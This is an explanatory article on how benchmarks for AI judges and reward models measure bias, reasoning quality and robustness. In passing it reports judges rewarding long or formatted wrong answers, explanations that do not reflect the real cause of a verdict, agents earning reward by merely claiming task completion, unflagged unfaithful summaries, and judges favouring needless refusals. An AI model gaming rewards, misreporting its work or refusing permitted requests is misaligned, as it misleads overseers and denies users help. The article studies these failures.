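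The benchmark has 1,327 prompts in chat, mathematics, code and safety. GPT-4o wrote the correct answers and most of the wrong ones, so a judge can't rely on recognising a stronger model's style. For chat, the researchers got GPT-4o to insert factual errors, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used answer keys or software tests to find a right one and a wrong one. For safety, the wrong answer is either a needless refusal or a harmful response from a model without safeguards.

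GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a short one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the correct answers average 40, 351 and 423 tokens. Comparing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt:

| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, formatted |
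|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Neutral | Style misleads | Style misleads |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Style helps | Neutral | Style misleads |
| **Correct answer: detailed, formatted** | Style helps | Style helps | Neutral |

Liu and colleagues call the three groups easy (style helps), normal (neutral) and hard (style misleads). The table shows some results from 2024, along with the scores an imaginary judge would get by looking only at style.

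| Judge | Style helps | Neutral | Style misleads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron 340B Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |
| Always picks the more elaborate style | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The Skywork model had the best average accuracy, but it did worse than random guessing when the wrong answer was longer or better formatted than the correct one. On these comparisons, its accuracy was lowest in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%). Training a chatbot with this judge could reward long, well-formatted wrong solutions over short correct ones.

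SOLAR, by contrast, did best when the correct answer was plainer. Its average is almost the same as BTRM's, but the two judges would train a chatbot toward different styles.

The training method made some difference too. The researchers compared scalar reward models with DPO models, whose implicit reward measures how much training has raised the probability of a response. Trained on HH-RLHF, the DPO model scored 62.1% and the scalar model 60.1%. The DPO model's score fell to 54.4% when the researchers used only its own probabilities, without comparing them to the starting model's. This may be because the comparison cancels out some of the starting model's bias toward a familiar style.

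### Recent RM-Bench scores

Scores have risen a lot since 2024, mostly because of judges that reason in writing before giving a verdict. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported the newer figures below in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* and also trained the last judge in the table.

| Judge | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024 | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 95.7% | 70.1% |
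| RM-R1 32B | 74.2% | 91.8% | 74.1% | 95.4% | 83.9% |
| Principles-Qwen32B | 80.4% | 92.0% | 77.0% | 95.5% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 74.9% | 95.5% | 84.4% | 93.6% | 87.1% |

Most of the gain is in mathematics and code, where a judge can work through the solution and find the mistake. Judging of chat responses has improved much less because the errors there are factual, and longer reasoning doesn't help a judge that lacks the relevant fact.

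The table gives scores by subject, not by whether style helped or misled. But to average 87.1%, the Qwen3 judge must have got at least 61.3% of the hard comparisons right, even if it made no mistakes on the easy and normal ones. It therefore handles misleading style better than the 2024 Skywork model, which got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right. The gap is wider if the Qwen3 judge made mistakes on the easy and normal comparisons.

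RM-Bench results for newer models are less clear. *JudgeProfile* (September 2026) lists two scores for each judge. Kimi K3 has 83.6% and 99.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 62.6% and 95.5%. The higher scores would mean that the benchmark is nearly solved, while the lower ones are no better than those of the judges in the table. The gaps are too large to treat either score as directly comparable with the older results.

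### Length, flattery and self-preference

RM-Bench varies length and formatting together in some comparisons, so its hard score measures their combined effect. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between a judge's verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers. That figure is easier to calculate but harder to interpret. Longer answers are sometimes better, so even an unbiased judge could show a positive correlation.

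One proposed correction is to score length separately, as NVIDIA did by collecting verbosity ratings for HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues tested this idea with Nemotron 340B, which gives each response a correctness score and a verbosity score. Ideally, a longer version of the same answer would get a higher verbosity score and the same correctness score. The correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only in safety. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped, so scoring length separately is not enough if the judge can't find the error.

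Developers can also limit how much a chatbot gains from length during RLHF, though this doesn't remove the judge's bias toward longer answers. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, had a judge compare each new answer with a reference answer and counted the new one as a loss if it was too long. A new answer could be up to 60% longer than a short reference, and this allowance fell gradually to 40% for long references, so the limit for a 2,000-token reference was 2,800 tokens.

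Judges of images and text have a similar weakness. In the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, Hu and colleagues found that judges were 27.7 to 49.3 percentage points more accurate when the better solution contained images than when it contained only text. With gaps that large, a judge that was right 80% of the time when the better solution contained images would be right only about 31% to 52% of the time when it contained only text. The difference is similar in size to many of the gaps between easy and hard comparisons in the 2024 RM-Bench results.

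Evidence on flattery is weaker. Judges could learn to prefer it from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena labels, which often favoured the more validating response. RM-Bench doesn't vary tone, so it can't test whether they do. A similar benchmark could present each correct and incorrect answer with and without praise for the user, then measure how much the praise changes the judge's accuracy.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of related models. The RewardBench 2 researchers found slight self-preference when they tested reward models. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by taking both answers in each pair from one model, so their benchmark can't measure how strong the tendency is.

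### JudgeBench: correctness before preference

Tan and colleagues argue that a judge should first consider whether an answer follows the instructions, then whether it is correct, and then whether people would like its style. If someone asks for the capital of Spain, the judge should prefer the wrong answer "Barcelona" to the true statement "1+1=2", which doesn't address the question. Style should matter only when two answers are equal in the first two respects.

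JudgeBench tests the second step with 350 pairs of answers, of which 154 are on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on code. The researchers took difficult questions with known answers and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions it got right only some of the time, and paired a correct answer to each with an incorrect one. They expected a model to have trouble judging answers to questions it can't answer reliably itself.

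Automatic checks sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format. A judge could then have succeeded by spotting the odd format, so the researchers also had GPT-4o-mini check each answer and dropped those on which the two methods disagreed. The benchmark may still be unusually hard for GPT-4o, because the pairs come from questions that model found difficult.

In 2024, the researchers described many strong models, including GPT-4o, as only slightly better than guessing. They seem to be comparing the models with a score of 50%, although a judge that flipped a coin for each order of the two answers would score only 25% under their rule. The table shows more recent results reported by Wang and colleagues.

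| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Code | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 59.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 78.8% |
| GRAM-R² | 90.9% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 61.9% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.4% | 89.8% | 82.1% | 95.2% | 82.0% |

The last two judges are one point apart overall, but GRAM-R² does much better on knowledge and the Qwen3 judge does much better on code. The code scores are based on only 42 pairs, so one pair changes the score by more than two points.

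*JudgeProfile* again lists two JudgeBench scores per judge, including 93.5% and 80.5% for Kimi K3 and 90.9% and 87.0% for Qwen 3.6 27B. All the scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 154, the size of the knowledge category, and several are impossible with 350 pairs. They probably cover only that category. If so, Kimi K3's 93.5% is close to GRAM-R²'s 90.9% and is not an 11-point improvement on the best overall score.

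The same judges did much worse at predicting preferences. On Arena-Expert, a set of Arena users' votes, every judge scored between 59% and 67%. Users can disagree even when both answers are correct, so a low score there doesn't mean a judge reasons badly.

### Comparing a judge's reasons with human reasons

A judge can still pick the better reply for a bad reason. Lai and colleagues give the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. One reply is sympathetic and uses a bulleted list, and the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge that picks the first reply because of its bullet points chooses correctly, but would probably also prefer an unkind reply with bullet points.

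To measure how often this happens, they used three existing sets of preference pairs. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro combined the comments of three human annotators into one reference explanation. For RewardBench 2 and the human-preference half of PPE, it was given the correct label and wrote the explanation itself. Gemini 3 Pro then identified the decisive points in each reference and checked whether the judge had mentioned them. Vague reasons, such as "more detailed", did not count.

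The table shows the results on HelpSteer3, where the references come from people. The last column is the share of all pairs with both a correct verdict and matching reasons.

| Judge | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts without matching reasons | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 79.9% | 12.5% | 69.9% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 76.0% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5, chat version | 77.5% | 20.5% | 61.5% |
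| GPT-OSS 120B | 76.5% | 37.9% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| RRM 32B | 74.7% | 59.0% | 30.6% |

Accuracy varies by six points, but the last column varies by almost 40. RRM 32B was trained specifically to judge, yet more than half of its correct verdicts lacked the decisive reasons. The researchers conclude that extended reasoning reduces the problem. Their GPT-5, Claude and small Qwen comparisons support this, but DeepSeek V3.2 had more mismatched reasons with extended reasoning than without it on all three datasets.

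Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate on HelpSteer3, 5.6%. It also wrote the references and graded the matches, so this result could reflect similar wording or self-preference. Its grading agreed well with people's, but this was checked on only 53 verdicts from a single judge. The method would also count a judge's valid reason as a mismatch if the reference didn't mention it.

Wang and colleagues use a more detailed measure, the average share of human reasons that a judge finds. GPT-5 divided the human comments in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons, and the researchers kept examples with three to seven of them. Each judge listed five reasons, and another model matched them to the human ones. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human reason, so a broad statement couldn't earn credit more than once.

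In one example, a user wanted adverts for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Human annotators gave four reasons for their preference, including that one response never mentioned the game's name and exceeded the limit. The explanation from OpenAI's o3 included three of the four. The smaller o3-mini chose the same response, but its explanation included none of them and instead listed the response's emoji and clear labels as strengths.

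The best of the 19 models found only about 40% of the reasons people gave. A judge can find the most important reason and miss the others, so this score doesn't mean that 60% of the models' correct verdicts were unjustified. If people list seven reasons, a judge limited to five can't score above 71%. It would help to know how often two people give the same reasons, because that is a more realistic target than 100%.

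Two grading models gave almost identical scores, and the ranking of judges was similar on a separate set of creative-writing examples.

The researchers use "deceptive alignment" to describe correct verdicts with poor reasons. In AI safety, the term usually refers to a model that hides its real goals during training, but their evidence shows only superficial reasoning.

### Training on reasons as well as verdicts

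Developers often train generative judges with a reward that depends only on the verdict. Three projects compared this with training that also rewards good reasons. Lai and colleagues gave a reward only if the verdict was right and the reasons matched. Wang and colleagues multiplied a verdict score of 0 or 1 by a score for the reasons, which is higher when the matching reasons come first. Suppose people gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. The score is:

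(1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42

If the matches are in fourth and fifth place, it is only 0.16. A wrong verdict gets zero however good the reasons are.

In the third project, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to write a list of criteria, compare the answers on each one, and then choose a winner. A separate model checked each comparison without seeing the other criteria or the final choice. The judge therefore couldn't earn full credit by declaring its preferred answer better on every criterion.

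All figures in the table are percentages, and higher is better. The first three rows use HelpSteer3. The starting judge in Chen and colleagues' row had already been trained to imitate example evaluations.

| Study and measure | Before | Trained on verdicts | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, 14B: correct verdicts with matching reasons | 60.0 | 53.1 | 70.8 |
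| Wang and colleagues: human reasons found | 25.1 | 21.1 | 37.2 |
| Chen and colleagues: match with human criteria | 30.2 | 27.4 | 35.3 |
| Wang and colleagues: human reasons found, creative writing | 23.9 | 16.8 | 25.3 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in every row, though it made the verdicts more accurate in the first and third. But Lai and colleagues' smaller 8B judge gave slightly better reasons on HelpSteer3 after verdict-only training. Wang and colleagues found that their judge praised one answer without comparing it with the other in 18% of its reasons before training, 62% after training on verdicts alone, and almost none after training on both verdicts and reasons.

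Training on reasons also improved the verdicts. Wang and colleagues' Qwen3 30B judge reached 82.0% on JudgeBench, against 75.7% for the verdict-only version, a difference of 22 pairs. However, all three projects included HelpSteer3 in their training data. On creative writing, which was new to the judge, training on reasons raised the score by only 1.4 points over the starting model. Most of its advantage over verdict-only training there came from the fact that verdict-only training lowered the score.

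Asking a judge for more written reasoning doesn't by itself improve its judgments. Yue and colleagues examined mistakes by a judge that wrote its own criteria for each question. In 34.2% of them, an important criterion was missing, and in 24.1% the criteria were too rigid or didn't suit the answers. The judge wrote the criteria before seeing the answers, so it couldn't base them on how the answers differed. In Chen and colleagues' method, the judge reads both answers first.

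### Whether the reasons determine the verdict

A judge's stated reasons may not have caused its verdict, even when they match human reasons. A judge could choose an answer because of its length and then write a sensible explanation, and checking that explanation would not reveal the effect of length.

Some experiments show that a judge's verdict may not follow from the reasons it gives. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted its own explanations. When Chen and colleagues removed the separate check on each criterion, the final verdicts kept improving while the individual comparisons became less reliable. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the judge adjusting its comparisons to support a choice it would have made anyway.

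The results of *Tampered ML* are consistent with this. The planted flaw was present whichever design came first, and the judges often named it in one of the two orders. Swapping the designs could still change the verdict, so the flaw alone did not determine it.

A stronger test is to change the feature cited in the judge's explanation. If the explanation cites an answer's sympathetic tone, researchers can make the tone neutral and leave the rest alone. They can then restore the tone and remove the bullet points. If only the second change alters the verdict, formatting mattered more than the explanation suggested.

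## How an average hides specific failures

INF-ORM, a scalar reward model built on Llama 3.1 70B, scores 76.5% on RewardBench 2. So does Claude Opus 4, which Malik and colleagues used as a generative judge. The two models have quite different scores in the benchmark's six domains.

| Domain | INF-ORM | Claude Opus 4 | Claude's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.1% | 82.7% | +8.6 |
| Mathematics | 69.9% | 74.9% | +5.0 |
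| Precise instruction following | 41.9% | 41.9% | 0 |
| Ties | 86.2% | 83.7% | −2.5 |
| Focus | 90.3% | 86.2% | −4.1 |
| Safety | 96.4% | 89.5% | −6.9 |

Compared with INF-ORM, Claude gains a total of 13.6 points on factuality and mathematics and loses a total of 13.5 on ties, focus and safety, so their averages are equal. INF-ORM got about 123 of the 475 factual questions wrong, and Claude about 82. On the 450 safety items, INF-ORM made about 16 mistakes and Claude about 47.

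A developer training a chatbot to answer medical questions would probably want the judge that catches more factual errors. INF-ORM may lead on safety partly because it favors refusals, which the safety domain always rewards.

### Different kinds of content

A judge can also treat two kinds of content in the same test differently. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with summaries in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of documents in which a large study appears to confirm a claim. One document in each pair has a claim that language models tend to accept, and the other has a claim they tend to reject. A faithful summary reports the document's claim either way, though it may add a separate disclaimer.

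The researchers used the Tulu 3 reward model to score faithful and unfaithful summaries. On subjective topics, such as politics and moral questions, it preferred the faithful summary in 97.4% of pairs. On safety topics, such as health misinformation and social bias, it did so in only 78.6%. The simple average of the two is 88%, which doesn't show that the reward model chose the unfaithful summary about eight times as often on safety topics as on subjective ones.

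The reward model's preference for faithful summaries weakened on safety topics, but it still favoured them in most pairs. A second way of pairing the summaries gave conflicting results, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

An average can also hide the effect of a change in training. Zahraei and colleagues removed the safety data from a chatbot's training and measured how much less faithful it was to claims it rejected than to claims it accepted. The overall gap fell only slightly, from 21.8 to 20.2 points after DPO training. But faithfulness improved by 7.5 points on safety topics and got slightly worse on factual and mathematical topics.

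### Domain averages and item averages

RewardBench 2 reports a domain average, in which each of the six domains counts for a sixth of the score. The alternative is an item average, in which each item counts equally and large domains therefore count for more. The two can be calculated from the same results:

domain average = sum of domain scores / number of domains

item average = sum of (domain score × items in domain) / total items

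The best judge in Malik and colleagues' table, the Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2, averages 84.1% across domains and 88.7% across items. The item average is higher because safety and focus, where this judge scores 96.7% and 98.4%, contain just over half of the 1,865 items but count for only a third of the domain average.

Both figures include the Ties score, which depends on the size of the score gaps as well as on whether the verdicts are correct. Without Ties, the judge averages 84.7% across domains and 89.2% across items.

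The choice of average can change the ranking. The last column of the table shows invented weights for a mathematics tutor, with 70% on mathematics and 30% on precise instructions.

| Judge | Domain average | Item average | Tutor's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1% | 88.7% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 80.4% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.4% | 84.4% | 68.9% |
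| INF-ORM | 76.5% | 81.3% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5% | 81.1% | 65.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro ranks second of the five by domain average, last by item average, and first by seven points with the tutor's weights, even though its verdicts are the same in every column.

Averaging over all items is not necessarily the right way to weight domains, because a domain's size depends partly on how many items survived filtering, which has little to do with how often users ask that kind of question. Equal weights are easier to defend as neutral, but they also reflect a choice about how much each domain matters. If the benchmark publishes its domain scores, a developer who knows roughly what users ask can choose better weights than either of these.

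INF-ORM and Claude Opus 4 are still almost tied when averaged by item, so switching to another general-purpose average may not reveal that two judges differ.

### How far chance can move a score

A domain score is an estimate from a limited number of items. A different set of prompts of the same kind would give a slightly different result. For a judge with accuracy p on n independent items, the approximate 95% margin is:

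margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The leading Skywork judge scored 66.3% on the 160 items that test precise instructions. The formula gives a margin of 7.3 points, so its accuracy on similar prompts could plausibly be from 59% to 74%.

| Domain | Items | Score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | 98.4% | ±1.1 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7% | ±1.7 |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6% | ±3.2 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6% | ±6.0 |
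| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3% | ±7.3 |

The benchmark would need about 2,100 items on precise instructions, more than it has across all domains, to reduce the margin of error in that domain to two points.

The domain average keeps large domains from dominating small ones, but it also gives more weight to the small domains' random errors. Across these five domains, its margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 for the item average. Mathematics and precise instructions have less than a fifth of the items but contribute about 86% of the domain average's variance.

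These margins apply to one judge at a time. To compare two judges on the same items, it helps to look only at the items where they disagree. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.9% on precise instructions, about seven fewer correct items than the Skywork judge. If the two judges disagreed on only seven items and Skywork was right on all of them, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. If they disagreed on 47 items and Skywork was right on 27, a gap at least that large would arise by chance nearly 40% of the time. The domain scores are the same in both cases, and only the verdicts on individual items can distinguish them, which is a good reason to publish those verdicts.

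The margins of error account only for chance in which items were included, not for labelling mistakes, which more items of the same kind would not fix.

### Opposite biases that cancel out

Some pairs in the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2 contain one solution with images, such as a sketch of the problem, and one with only text. GPT-5 picked the better solution in 88.2% of these pairs when that solution had images, but in 38.9% when it had only text. Its overall score of 70.2% on the reasoning task doesn't show this gap.

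Hu and colleagues report results separately for solutions with wrong answers and solutions with flawed reasoning. Their percentages are consistent with 144 mixed pairs in which the solution with images was better and 153 in which the text solution was better. The table uses those counts to combine the results.

| Judge | Solution with images is better | Text-only solution is better | All mixed pairs |
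|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.4% | 70.3% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5 | 88.2% | 38.9% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 12.4% | 47.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.9% | 10.5% | 45.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 43.1% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| Always picks the solution with images | 100% | 0% | 48.5% |

GPT-4.1 scores about the same as a rule that always picks the solution with images. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B are only two points apart across all mixed pairs, but Gemma errs because it strongly favours images, while Qwen is poor at the task in general. Hu and colleagues write that every judge had a strong bias towards images, but the smallest Qwen model appears to be an exception.

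Gemini 3 Pro has much less of this bias. Its two scores differ by about 16 points, calculated the same way as GPT-5's 49-point gap. The paper gives 17.9, which matches the gap on pairs with flawed reasoning alone.

The bias cancels out in the average because the benchmark has similar numbers of each kind of pair. GPT-5 would score 83% on mixed pairs if the solution with images were better in 90% of them, but only 44% if the text-only solution were better in 90%. A developer who used GPT-5 to train a model that rarely needs sketches would be closer to the second case, and might teach the model to add unnecessary sketches.

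The same thing happened with style in RM-Bench. In general, if a feature could influence a judge, a benchmark should include pairs in which that feature points to the right answer and pairs in which it points to the wrong one, and report the two scores separately.

### Easy cases that outnumber hard ones

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested judges of computer-use agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by operating websites and applications. The judge reads a record of what the agent did, including its stated reasoning and the last few screenshots, and decides whether the agent completed the task. Three people labelled each of the 1,019 records. Where they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the record together and decided.

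The best judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right on 89.7% of the records. The researchers also selected a harder set of 284 records, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. All 27 judges scored between 20 and 43 points lower on this set, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7%.

The harder records are part of the full set, so we can estimate how judges did on the other 735. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-4o, a much older model, were each right on about 97% of them. On the hard records, however, GPT-4o scored only 39.4%, 30 points below Opus 4.8. The hard records make up 28% of the benchmark but account for almost all of the difference between the two judges. Including the easier records reduces the gap to less than nine points.

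### Why accuracy can mislead on an uneven test

About 70% of the records in the hard set are failures. A judge that declared every task a failure would therefore score 69.7%, the same as Claude Opus 4.8. To avoid rewarding this, the researchers also report balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = (share of successes accepted + share of failures caught) / 2

A judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50% whatever the mix, just as it does when harmful and harmless requests are weighted equally. The table shows results on the hard set.

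| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.5% | 81.4% | 50.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.5% | 47.7% | 64.6% | 56.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% | 50.2% |
| Always says "failed" | 69.7% | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |

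Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 have the same accuracy, but Gemini accepts too many failures and Haiku rejects too many successes. Gemini scores much higher on balanced accuracy, which gives successes and failures equal weight, while Haiku scores little better than guessing.

Balanced accuracy still averages a judge's accuracy on successful tasks and on failed ones, so it can hide a weakness in either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 comes within two points of Claude Opus 4.8, even though Sonnet accepts more than half of the failed tasks. An agent trained with Sonnet as its judge would often earn a reward for merely claiming to have finished.

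Across all the judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by about three to one. The researchers think this is because judges rely on the agent's own account. Removing that account lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, much more than changing which screenshots the judge saw did.

The hard set has harder records and a larger share of failures, and either could explain the lower scores. If Qwen3-VL 30B had kept its full-set rates (99.8% of successes accepted and 46.3% of failures caught), the larger share of failures alone would have lowered its accuracy from 69.4% to 62.5%. The rest of the drop, to 31.1%, came from the harder records. The larger share of failures explains almost none of the drop for Claude Opus 4.8, because that model was about equally accurate on successes and failures.

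### Difficulty as a hidden weight

The mix of easy and hard items in a benchmark determines how much each kind counts toward the average, though nobody chose those weights explicitly. Suppose Judge A is right on 96% of easy pairs and 50% of hard ones, and Judge B is right on 93% and 65%. On a benchmark with nine easy pairs for every hard one, Judge A scores higher, 91.4% to 90.2%. With equal numbers of each, Judge B scores higher, 79% to 73%.

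Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, measured how common such imbalances are in 25 benchmarks of general AI ability. They did not study benchmarks for judges, but the same arithmetic applies. They estimated each item's difficulty from the results of models with a wide range of abilities, using a formula with the same shape as the Bradley-Terry model:

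P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

A model's ability and a question's difficulty replace the two items' strengths. This is better than counting how many models got a question wrong, because a failure by a strong model is more informative than one by a weak model.

The researchers put the difficulties on a scale from 0 to 1 and compared them with an even spread. In 10 of the 25 benchmarks, the items would have to move by an average of at least 0.1 to make the spread even. The researchers also proved a limit on how much an uneven spread can distort one model's measured lead over another. If the lead changes at a steady rate, by at most 30 points between the easiest and hardest items, an average shift of 0.1 can distort it by at most three points. A lead of more than three points on the intended mix of questions could not reverse.

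An even spread of difficulty is a default for when nobody knows which levels matter. A test meant to expose weaknesses, such as VL-RewardBench, can reasonably concentrate on hard pairs.

A benchmark can also lack items of a certain difficulty. A judge could then improve a lot at that level without any change in its score, however many times the developer repeats the test. These gaps matter most to developers who use a benchmark to monitor training.

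### One standard for different people

Most benchmarks have one correct label per pair, even when people would disagree. Suppose 80% of users prefer a short answer to a certain kind of question and 20% prefer a detailed one. A judge that always prefers the short answer agrees with 80% of the users' choices, but it is wrong every time for the users who prefer detail. No judge can do better than 80% here without information about the user, however good its general judgment is.

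*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests judges with that information. Each item has a question, a user profile, a chosen response that follows criteria specific to that user, and a rejected response that violates them. For instance, a profile might describe an experienced cook who wants ratios instead of step-by-step recipes.

This test measures whether a judge can apply the preferences in a person's profile. But if the rejected responses tend to be worse for everybody, a judge can ignore the profile and still score well. Rerunning the test without the profiles would measure how well a judge can do without them.

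A stricter design would pair each item with a second one that has the same question and responses but a profile changed so that the other response should win. A judge that ignored the profile would then get exactly one item in each pair right. Reporting accuracy for each group of users would also be useful, because a personalised judge could still work much better for common preferences than for rare ones.

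### Stable scores and unstable verdicts

An ordinary benchmark presents each item in one wording, so it can't show whether a small change would alter the verdict. ReWordBench tests this by rewording items from the original RewardBench. Malik and colleagues cite it as evidence that reward models can be surprisingly brittle.

An overall score can stay almost the same while many individual verdicts change, because new mistakes and new correct answers can offset each other. In the tests of computer-use judges, changing which screenshots the judge saw moved average accuracy by less than half a point but changed 5–7% of verdicts. Running the same judge again on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6–9%. If a judge labels 100,000 records for training, several thousand labels could depend on chance, even though a second run would produce almost the same accuracy.

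*Reward Auditor* compares each pair with its altered version instead of comparing two averages. It uses the judge's confidence, which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the better response wins. Suppose an alteration has these effects on five pairs:

| Pair | Confidence before | Confidence after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
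| 4 | 0.70 | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

Accuracy is 100% before and after, because every confidence is above 0.5. The average drop in confidence is 0.066. The method divides this by the standard deviation of the drops, 0.063, to get an effect size of about 1.0.

The next step is to check whether the loss could be due to chance. If the alteration had no systematic effect, each loss would be as likely to be negative as positive. The researchers therefore flip the signs of the losses at random many times and see how often the result is at least as extreme as the real one. With B random flips, of which c are at least as extreme, the p-value is:

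p = (c + 1) / (B + 1)

Five pairs have 32 possible combinations of signs, and two of them give an average loss of at least 0.066. A loss that large would therefore occur by chance about 6% of the time, so five pairs are too few to pass the usual 5% threshold.

Testing many alterations raises the risk of false alarms. A judge with no weaknesses would have a 40% chance of failing at least one of ten independent tests at the 5% threshold. The method can correct for this with a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which makes the threshold stricter to limit the expected share of false alarms among the reported weaknesses.

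### What the audit found

The researchers made five alterations to the prompts and five to the responses for RM-Bench's chat questions. Extra spaces around punctuation significantly reduced the confidence of only three of the 26 reward models. Replacing words in the responses with synonyms affected 20, and translating the responses affected 22.

Some of the results differ greatly from the RewardBench 2 ranking. The leading Skywork judge's confidence fell on six of the ten alterations, with an effect size of 0.55 for translation. Skywork's older model based on Gemma 2 27B scores more than eight points lower on RewardBench 2, but its confidence did not fall significantly on any of the ten.

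The leading judge also became more confident when the responses were longer (effect size −0.38) or formatted with Markdown (−0.49). Its average effect across all ten alterations is only about 0.12, because these gains offset much of the losses. The average therefore hides both its weakness on translations and its sensitivity to length and formatting.

An effect size of 0.55 means that the average loss in confidence was 0.55 standard deviations of the losses, not 55 points. A tiny but consistent loss can therefore have a large effect size. If confidence fell by an average of one point, with a standard deviation of one point, the effect size would be 1.0 even though few verdicts would change. The audit would be easier to use if it also reported the average loss in points and the share of verdicts that changed.

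Some alterations may also change more than the researchers intended. A synonym can alter the meaning of a technical answer, and a translation can introduce a mistake. Some loss of confidence would be justified in these cases.

### The case for an overall score

An overall score helps a developer shortlist from a hundred judges, since comparing hundreds of domain scores by hand isn't practical. It is also more precise than the scores it combines. The leading Skywork judge's margin of error is two points on the average of five domains but more than seven on precise instructions alone.

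Fixing the formula in advance also limits cherry-picking. If a benchmark publishes 20 scores and no average, almost every developer can find one on which their judge ranks first, and some of those leads will be luck.

Abilities also tend to be correlated. A judge built on a stronger language model will often be better in several domains at once, and the average captures that. Malik and colleagues found that the overall score predicted Best-of-N results well, which would be unlikely if it combined unrelated abilities.

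Replacing the average with the score in the worst domain could make a judge look weak just because its developer tested it in more domains. Suppose a judge's true accuracy is 80% in each of five domains, with 125 items per domain. By chance, its lowest domain score would average about 76%, and adding more domains would push it lower. The worst score is a useful warning only when reported with its margin of error and alongside the average.

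### What to report alongside it

An overall score is therefore most useful at the top of a longer report. The table shows what such a report could include, with published results for the leading Skywork judge where available.

| Information | Result for the leading Skywork judge |
|---|---|
| Overall score and margin | 84.7% ± 2.0 on five domains of RewardBench 2 |
| Worst domain and margin | 66.3% ± 7.3 on precise instructions |
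| Accuracy when refusing is right | 96.7% |
| Accuracy when answering is right | RewardBench 2 has no such items |
| Results when a feature helps and when it misleads | RewardBench 2 does not separate them |
| Effect of rewording | Significant loss of confidence on 6 of 10 alterations |

The missing result on harmless requests matters most for anyone training a chatbot. XSTest's harmless prompts could help provide that result, and RM-Bench could provide the comparison of features.

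The kind of mistake can matter as well as the number. When summarising documents whose claims conflicted with safety training, a Tulu 3 chatbot and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reported the claim unchanged in fewer than 40% of cases. Claude refused in 46.6% of cases, and the user can see a refusal. The Tulu model stated the opposite of the document's claim in 46.9% of cases, with no sign of the change. If a judge scored both outputs as "unfaithful", training with that judge would not favour the visible failure over the hidden one.

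## Whether benchmark scores predict results in use

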